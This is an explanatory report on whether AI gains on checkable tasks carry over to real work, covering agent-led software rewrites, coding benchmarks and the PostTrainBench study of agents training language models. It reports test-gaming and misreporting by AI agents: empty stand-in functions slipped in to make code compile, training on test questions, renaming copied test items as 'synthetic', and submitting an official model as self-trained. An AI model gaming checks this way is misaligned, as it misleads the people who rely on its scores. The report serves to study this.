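| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 29 | 25 |
| 4 | 53 | 39 |
| 6 | 89 | 56 |

With noisy measurements, nobody could tell the two curves apart before period 3 or 4. Anthropic says Claude's code has only just reached the quality of human code, which is roughly where a model that imitates human code would start to level off. Favaro and Clark expect Claude's code to be better than human code within a year. If engineers who don't know who wrote the code then judge Claude's to be better, that would be evidence against a plateau at the human level.

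Published research mostly fits Ord's account. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that help improve themselves. It ranked the feedback signals these systems use, with formal verifiers as the strongest and a model's unaided opinion of its own work as the weakest. Systems with stronger signals improved more. Training on self-generated data worked for code and mathematics, but results got worse where answers could not be checked.

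In one study from the survey, nine language models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. Contract reviews could likewise become better written each year while still missing the same clauses. But the survey can't settle whether gains carry over, because it covers only published research, and the leading labs leave much of their work unpublished.

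Ord also doubts that capabilities will arrive together. He compares a very intelligent AI to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would still lack the experience to be a partner in a law firm. The lag between intelligence and senior-level competence could be from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Ord told Wiblin that many copies of an AI might shorten this lag by pooling their experience, practicing in simulations or learning from less data. But no number of copies can gain experience of an event that hasn't happened yet. For example, if a demand forecaster has no data from a recession, running more copies of it won't solve the problem.

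Ord holds these views tentatively. His median date for the arrival of AI that could transform the world is 2038, but he can't rule out that it will arrive within months.

### Practice has to be cheap as well as checkable

Karpathy had already said that a training environment must be resettable. Patel considers this as important as the check, and gives computer use as an example of work that is easy to check but hard to reset. In computer use, a model operates ordinary websites and programs through the screen. The results can be checked by seeing, for example, whether an item was ordered. Yet by mid-2026 models had improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding.

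Patel's explanation is that computer use isn't "grindable". A thousand agents can practice coding by working on the same problem at once, each in its own identical copy of the software. But they can't all practice the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect the bots and block them. Labs can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for agents to practice on, but so far this has taken a lot of human labor.

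Both kinds of task have a check, so the check can't explain the difference. A possible explanation is that, as Patel says, models see far less good visual material than text before this training starts, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build faithful imitations of common programs by itself. That would support this explanation, while rapid progress without such imitations would weaken it.

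For some work, no imitation is adequate. Patel's examples are winning court cases, building a business and getting a candidate elected. The results take months or years, and nobody can rerun the events a thousand times with one action changed to find out what made the difference. Contract review has some of the same problems. It may take a dispute four years later to show whether a clause was worth fighting over, and the firm has only one signed version to learn from.

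Patel's second doubt is that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones. The evidence is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model may get worse if it trains on short contexts and then has to work with long ones. Patel admits to perhaps reading too much into the remark, which does seem to be about how much text a model can take in rather than how long a project lasts. In software, at least, models have learned to do longer tasks. According to Favaro and Clark, in March 2024 models could complete tasks that would take a person about four minutes. A year later they could complete tasks that would take an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours.

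However, these tasks were mostly self-contained. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* observes that tasks in such measurements tend to be closed-ended and need no extra context, while real tasks are bundled together and hard to separate. It gives the example that a model can write a reasonable email faster than any person, but handling email hasn't been automated.

Optimists reply that the model can learn the context on the job. New employees often need six months to become useful, and a large enough context window could hold six months of notes and messages, so the model's weights would not have to change. On this view, it doesn't matter much that training takes far more data than a person needs, because the lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

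Patel thinks that an ever-growing store of context would take too much memory, and would lose what the model had learned once the session ended. One alternative is on-policy self-distillation, which moves the lessons of a session into the weights:

1. The model works with a user for, say, a week and builds up a long record of what happened.
2. The user approves or rejects the week's work.
3. After an approval, a training program takes the model without that record and adjusts its weights until its predictions come closer to those of the model with the record.

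The method needs no automatic check of the outcome, so it could train models for work that reinforcement learning can't. Patel imagines models improving this way by the end of 2027, each time at tasks close to those they can already do, so he doesn't expect hard-to-check work to stay with people permanently. But the customer still has to judge the work in step 2. If lawyers approve a week of contract reviews without reading them closely, the method will train the model on its mistakes as if they were good work.

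### A growing gap, and what measurement leaves out

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but the drugs then have to go through years of clinical trials. They think analysts should start from this delay and next ask how to make the trials faster.

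Part of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence is that expert reviewers rejected papers that agents had produced from open research questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they add that agents should speed up narrow work with a clear score, such as making AI systems more efficient. They don't think this will lead to broad gains, but they plan to repeat their tests on new models and watch how far progress on verifiable tasks goes. One round of results can show a gap between narrow and open-ended work, but they will need repeated tests to show that it is growing.

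A related objection to the claim that every measured skill follows one curve is that these skills may be rising together because they are the ones labs can train. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that developers can optimize for any task specified precisely enough to become a benchmark. The objection is strong against benchmarks but weaker against Anthropic's session data, which come from whatever its staff happened to be doing, although nearly all of that was technical work at an AI company.

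### From a skill to a job

Narayanan (2026) gave the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Narayanan argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because inventions affect the economy only after people have built products around them and organizations have adapted. This argument would apply even if skills transferred perfectly. Narayanan does expect jobs to change radically, and allows that self-improving AI could upset the framework.

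In a September 2026 note, Narayanan distinguishes automating a task from automating the process it belongs to. People will hand over anything they understand well enough to specify, and keep the "interstitial" tasks, which are essential but hard to formalize. In contract review, a model might flag an unusual indemnity clause, but someone would still have to remember that the supplier helped out during a shortage, call the supplier's lawyer, and decide whether to accept the clause. Narayanan predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden change.

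The precedent is software, where many people had expected a year earlier that output would grow enormously and engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but according to Narayanan, they release software moderately faster, still need engineers, and have yet to show clear benefits for users. He says the precedent is not a guarantee. His prediction is also hard to test, because a task stops counting as interstitial as soon as AI takes it over. A better test would be whether the hours people spend on a finished piece of work keep falling.

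Both sides refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With a hundredfold speedup (s = 100), the whole job becomes 2 times faster if AI can do half of it (f = 0.5), 9 times faster if it can do 90%, and 50 times faster if it can do 99%. Favaro and Clark consider a future near the upper end of this range, in which people spend most of their time setting direction, which is only a few percent of the work. Narayanan expects the interstitial tasks to add up to more than a few percent. A firm could find its own f for contract review by recording for a few weeks how its lawyers spend their time.

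### Where the views part

Although their forecasts differ, these authors all think AI improves fast where a program can check the result, and most expect it to change office work a great deal. They disagree on four points.

**Whether agents can do the training.** Clark thinks AI can already do most of the engineering in AI research. Ord replies that research also means deciding which experiments to run and inventing new ideas, and that current systems haven't demonstrated either ability. This limitation may hardly matter for training a ticket sorter, because known methods should be enough. It matters more for contract review, where somebody first has to work out what to measure.

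**Whether people can make checks and trust them.** Foody and the founders of Mechanize expect a large industry to build tasks and graders for most jobs. Ord's cafe and Patel's court cases have measurable results, but these arrive too late or cost too much to train on. A firm would need a faster substitute, such as a lawyer's grade, and would have to test whether it still matches the real result after a model has trained against it.

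Favaro and Clark expect softer skills to keep improving along with checkable ones, Kapoor and colleagues see them falling behind, and Patel calls it an open empirical question. A firm can run a small test by setting aside contracts it has never shared outside the firm, giving them to each new general model, and having lawyers grade the reviews without knowing which model wrote them. Rising grades would not prove that skill carries over from checkable work, since the lab may have trained on other firms' contracts, but the firm could use them to judge whether it can wait for better general models.

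Foody treats teaching a model as a one-time expense that a lab can recover from many customers. In Patel's scheme, each customer has to judge the model's work every week. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic because its agents write so much code. Narayanan thinks people should keep doing some of the reviewing, even when it slows them down, because it keeps them in control.

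## What a passing test shows in software

Software should be the easiest field for automating work that can be checked. Programmers wrote automatic tests for their own use long before agents existed. Most tests run in seconds or minutes, and an agent loses little by discarding a failed attempt. But a program can pass every test and still be one its owners would refuse to deploy.

### What tests catch and miss

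Suppose the firm with the support tickets has a small program that reads each email, finds the order number and puts the ticket in a queue. Its programmers could write several kinds of test:

- A unit test runs one small piece of the program by itself. For example, it gives the function that finds order numbers the text "re: order 40718" and expects 40718.
- An integration test runs several pieces together, perhaps by sending an email to a test mailbox and looking for the ticket in the right queue. It can reveal that two pieces, each correct by itself, disagree about how to write a date.
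- A regression test guards something that already works. If an empty subject line once crashed the program, a programmer adds a test with an empty subject line and runs it after every later change.

The SWE-bench benchmark gives agents real issues from open-source projects and checks their changes with tests of both new and old behavior. Epoch AI explains that some tests must fail before the agent's change and pass after it, while others must pass both before and after.

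All of these tests run the program on inputs that somebody chose. They miss faults that appear only on other inputs and anything that doesn't affect the output, such as confusing names, duplicate functions, or a design that will make later features hard to add. Security flaws are especially easy to miss because they often depend on input that no ordinary customer would send, like an email written so that the program runs part of it as a database command.

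A test suite may omit requirements that nobody wrote down, or it may enforce one that the programmer had no way to know. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that required a warning with exact wording, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI had professional developers screen the tasks, which left 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI then examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid, which suggests that about 6% of the whole set was still faulty.

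### The rewrites of 2026

The most impressive results from test-driven agents in 2026 were rewrites of large programs in another programming language. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, moved it to Rust in 11 days to get rid of a class of memory errors that Rust's compiler mostly rejects. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

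1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned this into a written guide, and agents tried it on three files.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 Zig files. For each change, two other agents looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning. None of the code worked yet.
3. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents divided among themselves.
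4. Agents ran the test suite and fixed whatever failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates the job would have taken three engineers about a year and says the team would never have done it.

The existing tests made this possible. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run unchanged on the new program. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner also confirmed by hand that the tests were running. This was a sensible precaution because earlier, when the goal was to get the code to compile, agents had put empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors.

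Even so, the new version passed the tests with 19 faults that the old version didn't have. One cut the number of file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the new limit. Another printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Nineteen is a small number for a program this size, and the team has fixed all of them. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the last Zig version, which had presumably passed much the same tests. Both versions could therefore pass while containing faults that users would notice.

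Sumner wanted more than a passing test suite before a release. After merging the new code, the team completed 11 rounds of security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers around the clock, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and other faults. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Anthropic put the Rust version into Claude Code in June, and Sumner reports that it started faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise.

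GitHub took a slower route with the runtime of its Copilot agent, the part that runs the agent's loop. Bun's agents had translated everything at once, but GitHub replaced its TypeScript code piece by piece, using an interface that lets old and new code call each other, and kept releasing new versions throughout. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that it produced 800,000 lines of production Rust and says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the work in 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to approve. That is roughly 6,000 lines of finished code per request, more than a person can read closely in a day, so the reviewers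 must have relied heavily on the tests.

Other projects followed the same pattern. Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, used agents to rewrite the version-control program Git in Rust. He reports in *Grit* that the result passes Git's entire test suite. Anthropic describes a weekend port of a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, which ended with a check that the two versions behaved alike.

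### Why a rewrite suits an agent

Most programs have no complete description of what they should do, but a rewritten program can be checked against the old one. An agent can run both versions on thousands of inputs, including unusual ones, and compare the outputs without asking a person, which largely removes the oracle problem.

A small port by the browser project Ladybird shows how strict the comparison can be. Its developer, quoted by Willison (2026), required the new Rust code to produce output byte-for-byte identical to that of the old C++ code. The port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, with no regressions. The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts and could also use test262, a public test suite for JavaScript.

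The old program supplies a design as well as answers. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure, so the agents had few design decisions to make. Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code. The tests didn't measure readability or design, but much of both carried over from code that people had written. The success of these rewrites is therefore weaker evidence about programs that agents design themselves.

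The agents also copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and it caused a crash only when another mistake in the port made it reachable. Comparing outputs can't reveal an error that both versions share. The comparison is also less reliable when the output depends on timing, network traffic or chance, because two correct runs may differ.

### A controlled version

The rewrites are success stories chosen by the people who carried them out. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, tests the same idea under controlled conditions, but without the old source code. The agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs, such as a compression tool or a programming-language interpreter. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has to work out the new program's structure itself.

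The new program has to produce exactly the same text as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent never sees 34% of them, so it can't pass by storing a table of expected answers. Scoring takes place on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent can't just call it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark's rule doesn't count them as complete because they failed one test of a rarely used date command. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, while every model failed the most complex programs. Leading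 models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to a summary in Clark (2026).

These programs are open source, so the models had probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that the models succeeded on some programs the screen didn't flag and failed on some that it did. Memorization may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

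MirrorCode is good evidence that an agent with a reliable oracle and a large budget can rebuild a substantial program without copying its structure. The MirrorCode score doesn't depend on whether anyone would want to maintain the result.

### Patches that maintainers would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how often working code is also acceptable code. Four maintainers, the developers who run an open-source project and normally decide which code it accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or sets of changes to a program's code. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and dealt with 95 issues in the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

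The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were still unacceptable. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem, so differences in taste don't fully explain the gap.

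The reverse error, a valid patch failing the tests, was rare. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. Failing the tests was therefore much stronger evidence that a patch was bad than passing them was that it was good.

METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after getting comments. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now over a year old. However, METR told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which made approval easier.

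The patches were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in METR's earlier study, in which its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Larger changes leave more room for poor design, so the gap could well be wider for them. METR found some sign that approval by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but this mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

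Microsoft has data on maintainers' real decisions. Between May 2025 and March 2026, GitHub's Copilot agent submitted 878 pull requests to the code of .NET, Microsoft's software platform. The maintainers merged 535 and closed 253 without merging them, a success rate of 68% among the requests they had decided on. The rate for Microsoft's own staff was 87%. Copilot could revise its work after comments, which may be why it did better than the agents in METR's study. But people chose which tasks to give Copilot, so its tasks and the staff's weren't necessarily equally hard.

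### Grading for taste

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* measures the gap with newer models and harder tasks. It has 100 tasks, half of them private, from 12 open-source projects. Most of the tasks are based on the work of engineers with at least 100 contributions to the project. The instructions read like a message from a colleague. In one, the agent is told that a database backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system, and is asked to find out why.

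Short instructions allow many valid solutions, some of which a fixed set of tests might reject. For new features, a second agent writes tests to fit each solution, following an expert's recipe. A solution that passes all the tests counts as a "basic" solve. To count as a "tasteful" solve, it must also meet the task's rubric, avoid bloat, follow the project's practices and compare well with an expert's solution. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the code's quality and its fit with the project. The threshold is fairly low, since any average above 2 out of 5 is enough.

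In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 39.3% tasteful solves. Dividing the tasteful rate by the basic rate gives the share of working solutions that were also good enough to keep:

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of working solutions that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
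| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, basic solves rose by 18 points and tasteful solves by only 4. This would fit with training on tests improving mainly what tests measure. But Opus 5.5 then gained about 5 points in tasteful solves with no gain in basic ones, so code quality can also improve separately. The changes of 4 or 5 points may be partly chance, because a score near 35% on about 100 tasks has a standard error of roughly 5 points.

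The benchmark's history is another reason for caution about small differences. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) recorded a tasteful score of 24.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July. By the end of the month, the same model had 34.7%. Ehrenberg (2026) explains in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that, in between, Snorkel AI had started to run each task three times, replaced its single judge with the panel of two, and restored some tasks it had excluded because a model had cheated on them. The change of judges can't explain the increase, because the new judges gave slightly lower scores on average than the old one.

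Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%, with 33 tasteful solves out of 95 tasks each. Only 13 tasks got a tasteful solve from all three models, while 55 got one from at least one model. A firm that ran all three and always recognized a good solution would get 58% instead of 35%, but it would need a judge of quality as well as a test suite.

All of these checks rest on the assumption that the agent should write something. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark paper on whether agents can act like senior engineers, points out that sometimes the right output is no code. For example, a customer may report intended behavior as a bug. An agent could "fix" it, write a test for the new behavior and pass that test.

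### Which software work already has an oracle

Software work differs a great deal in how much of the check exists before the work starts:

| Work | Check that usually exists | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a program to another language | The old program and its tests | Tests for behavior the suite doesn't cover |
| Making a program faster | The old program's outputs and a timer | A realistic workload |
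| Implementing a public standard | A shared test suite, for some standards | Decisions where the standard is vague |
| Fixing a reported bug | Regression tests for everything else | A test that reproduces the bug |
| Adding a feature | Regression tests for old behavior | A decision about what the feature should do, then tests for it |
| Improving security | Known attacks and fuzzing | A list of what an attacker must not be able to do |
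| Making code easier to maintain | Regression tests, to show that nothing else changed | A reviewer's judgment |

For the first two kinds of work, a firm with a good test suite can leave most of the checking to programs and have people look at samples. A firm without one can have an agent record what the old program does on many real inputs, and use those records as tests. A bug fix also needs a test that reproduces the fault, but this is often easy to write and remains useful afterwards. New features are harder because someone has to decide what customers should get, and an agent that writes both the feature and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both.

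The firm's ticket program could fall under the first row or the fifth. If the firm wants the same sorting rules in a new language, last year's emails and the old program are a sufficient oracle. The old program can't be the oracle for a model meant to sort better than the old rules, because every improvement would count as an error.

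## Whether agents can train a language model for a stated task

An agent that trains a model has no old version to check its work against, unlike an agent that rewrites a program. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can train models. Each agent was given a base model and a benchmark, and told to improve the model's score as much as it could without human help. A firm that names a task and waits for a specialist model would be asking for much the same thing.

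### What the agents had to do

Each run pairs one of four small base models with one of seven benchmarks. The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. The benchmarks are:

- AIME 2025, competition mathematics
- GSM8K, word problems at grade-school level
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions with four possible answers
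- HumanEval, short Python functions that the model has to complete from a description
- BFCL, or function calling, where the model turns a request into a correctly written command for another program
- ArenaHard-Writing, creative writing
- HealthBench-Easy, conversations about health.

A program can mark the first five. For writing and health advice, another language model does the grading.

The agent has ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip that rents for up to $3 an hour, and it can use the internet. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested method. It may run the benchmark's scoring script as often as it likes, but it may not train on the test questions, change the script, or submit a model that it didn't train from the given base model. A second agent then checks the code for violations. A run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

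Letting agents use the scoring script freely slightly inflates their results. An agent can try several versions of its model on the real test and keep the best one, which favors versions that scored well on those questions by chance. A firm can avoid this by keeping a second test set that the agent cannot query.

### One run from start to finish

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval:

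1. The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the clock and the chip, and tried the base model on 20 problems. The model solved none.
2. It searched the web for programming examples and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning. The script threw out any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test.
3. It started to train on 203,178 examples, going through them twice. After 5 hours and 43 minutes the job was 38% done, and then it hit a time limit.
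4. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the number that the model processed at once. This time the training finished.
5. The new model wouldn't load. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs an extra configuration file, and downloaded the file. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
6. In the last hour, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples. The result solved 37.3%, and the agent submitted it.

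The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to $30 for the chip. The training improved the model, since the base model scores only 0.5% when given a few solved problems in its prompt and no further training.

The agent wasted more than half of the time on step 3. At the speed it was running, the job needed nearly 15 hours, which an engineer would have seen from the progress bar within minutes. But the agent recovered from two failures by itself, and the second required some investigation.

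### How the score works

The seven benchmarks differ a lot in difficulty, so Rank and colleagues use a weighted average. They average an agent's results on each benchmark over the four base models, then give the benchmark the weight

1 / (official score − base score)

and scale the seven weights so that they add up to 1. The official score belongs to the versions that the models' developers released after their own post-training. The base score belongs to the untrained base models.

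On AIME, the official models score 29.2% and the base models 1.7%, a gap of 27.5 points. On BFCL, they score 85.0% and 1.5%, a gap of 83.5 points. After scaling, AIME has a weight of 0.2265 and BFCL 0.0746. One point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much, but the gap on BFCL is about three times as large, so closing either gap completely adds 6.2 points to the total.

The same is true of the other five, so the official models' overall lead over the base models (51.1% against 7.5%) consists of seven equal parts. The score in effect measures the average share of the gap that an agent closes.

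### Results in March 2026

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, which is three times the base models' score and less than half the official models' score. It closed 36% of the gap between the two. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
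| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% ± 3.5 | 29.2% |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% ± 5.2 | 70.2% |
| BFCL | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% ± 17.8 | 85.0% |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% ± 5.8 | 36.2% |
| GSM8K | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% ± 19.3 | 87.0% |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% ± 3.7 | 43.3% |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% ± 13.1 | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% ± 1.8 | 51.1% |

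Epoch AI describes the average as a measure of broad post-training competence because it covers many combinations. But in March, more than a third of the best agent's gain came from function calling alone.

Another quarter came from GPQA, where 25.5% is about what a model would get by guessing among four answers. The base models did worse than chance because they often failed to answer in the required format. A model that had learned only to name one of the four options, without learning any science, would have earned nearly the same credit. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, just by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers.

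Outside function calling, putting a few worked examples in the prompt worked about as well as ten hours of automated research. The examples require no training and score 18.1% overall (third column of the table). On the six benchmarks other than function calling, averaged with the same weights, the examples score 19.4% and Opus 4.6 scores 18.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the two used different prompt formats and Opus 4.6 lost points for breaking the rules. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost none, scores only 18.3%.

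In function calling, by contrast, the examples hardly help, but training helps a great deal. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, which is more impressive because Hugging Face, its developer, had trained the official version for tool use. Rank and colleagues also count Gemma-3-4B's 33% on GPQA as a win over the official 31%, but with 448 questions, chance could easily produce a two-point difference.

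The agents barely improved the models on AIME, even though its answers are easy to check. This is evidence against the view that a good check is enough. A score of 5% on the 30-problem test means one or two correct answers. The official models of this size do much better, but their developers had far more computing power and time.

### Why one run is not enough

The same agent can get very different results on the same task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on BFCL with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Three rounds that scored 1.5%, 1.5% and about 89% would produce those figures. Some of the low scores are penalties for cheating, but a model that passed the test by cheating is no more useful to a firm than an untrained one.

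Many agents also stopped long before their time was up. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex took less than an hour at its medium reasoning setting and scored 13.8%. At the high setting, it took an hour and 39 minutes and scored 17.8%. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour, so the researchers dropped the longer runs. More time doesn't always help. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten.

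The program a model runs in can also affect its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex program and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. For Opus 4.5, the choice of program made almost no difference.

The agents could have used any training method, but all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. One agent tried training on pairs of better and worse answers, but only once. Otherwise the agents kept the same method and changed the data and settings. Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task.

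This may have been a sensible choice. If a model solves 1.7% of problems, as the base models do on AIME, all eight attempts in a group will fail 87% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Ten hours on one chip is also little time for the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs. But Rank and colleagues think that matching the official models will probably take reinforcement learning, copying from stronger models, or a new method.

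A firm can partly make up for the unreliability by paying for several runs. If one run in three succeeds, five runs have an 87% chance of at least one success, and they would cost under $200 at the price of the HumanEval run. The firm would still need a test set that the agents haven't seen to tell which run succeeded. Repetition doesn't help with a task like AIME, where every run gets about the same score.

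### What the cheating audit found

At first the agents seemed to respect the rules. They noted as they worked that they must not train on test data, and most looked for similar public datasets instead. In one case, Claude was about to use the official version of a Qwen model, but it reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

When Rank and colleagues tested more agents, their automated judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 of these cases in 84 runs. Eight of them came from its 12 HumanEval runs, so if each flag belongs to a different run, it broke the rules in two-thirds of those runs.

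The agents got test material into the training data in four ways:

- They loaded the test set directly. MiniMax M2.5 took all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in the code saying that this was to overfit.
- They copied test questions into their scripts as "synthetic" examples. Opus 4.6 once added "_custom" to the names of copied functions and left everything else the same.
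- They studied the test and wrote data to match. Opus 4.6 went through the BFCL questions its model had failed, by number, and generated examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 did something similar with the grading criteria of HealthBench.
- They used public datasets that already contained test problems.

Kimi K2.5 also failed repeatedly to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B and then submitted the official version as its own work. The script said so openly.

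Some of the violations may have been mistakes. The BFCL test questions are labelled "train" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used them with three of the four base models. The same agent produced the 89% on function calling. That run must have passed the judge to keep its score, but Rank and colleagues warn that the judge can miss violations. Opus 4.6's average of 75.9% is better evidence that agents can teach function calling, although that agent has a worse record overall.

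In another failure, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but did so after several more hours of failed training. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then because the run was so long. If so, a firm could reduce the problem by repeating its rules during the run, or better, by withholding access the agent doesn't need.

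Rank and colleagues suggest that cheating increases with ability, because the best agent also cheated the most. The evidence is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. The audit does show that an agent's high score needs checking, either by someone who reads the training data or on a test the agent couldn't have found.

### How the scores have changed

Scores rose quickly from one Anthropic model to the next:

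| Model | Date of release or test | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 23.2% | 36% |

Standard deviations of two to five points make any single step in the rise uncertain, but not the rise as a whole. In the version of *PostTrainBench* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the best agent scores 27.9%, which closes 47% of the gap to the official models but leaves it 23 points behind them. The score is also below the roughly 30% that better formatting and instruction following might achieve.

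The changelog on the *PostTrainBench* website shows Claude Opus 4.7 taking first place in April 2026. It also lists extra runs for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. According to the website, the official models aren't directly comparable because their training usually took more than ten hours on one chip.

OpenAI's July launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports higher scores on a variant called PostTrainBench Lite. The flagship model Sol scores 50.3% and the cheaper Terra 51.5%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.5. These scores can't be compared directly with the official models' 51.1%, because that figure comes from the full benchmark and OpenAI gives no Lite score for the official models. The results show fast progress between two generations of models, but they don't show that agents have caught up with human teams.

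### Giving agents a routine

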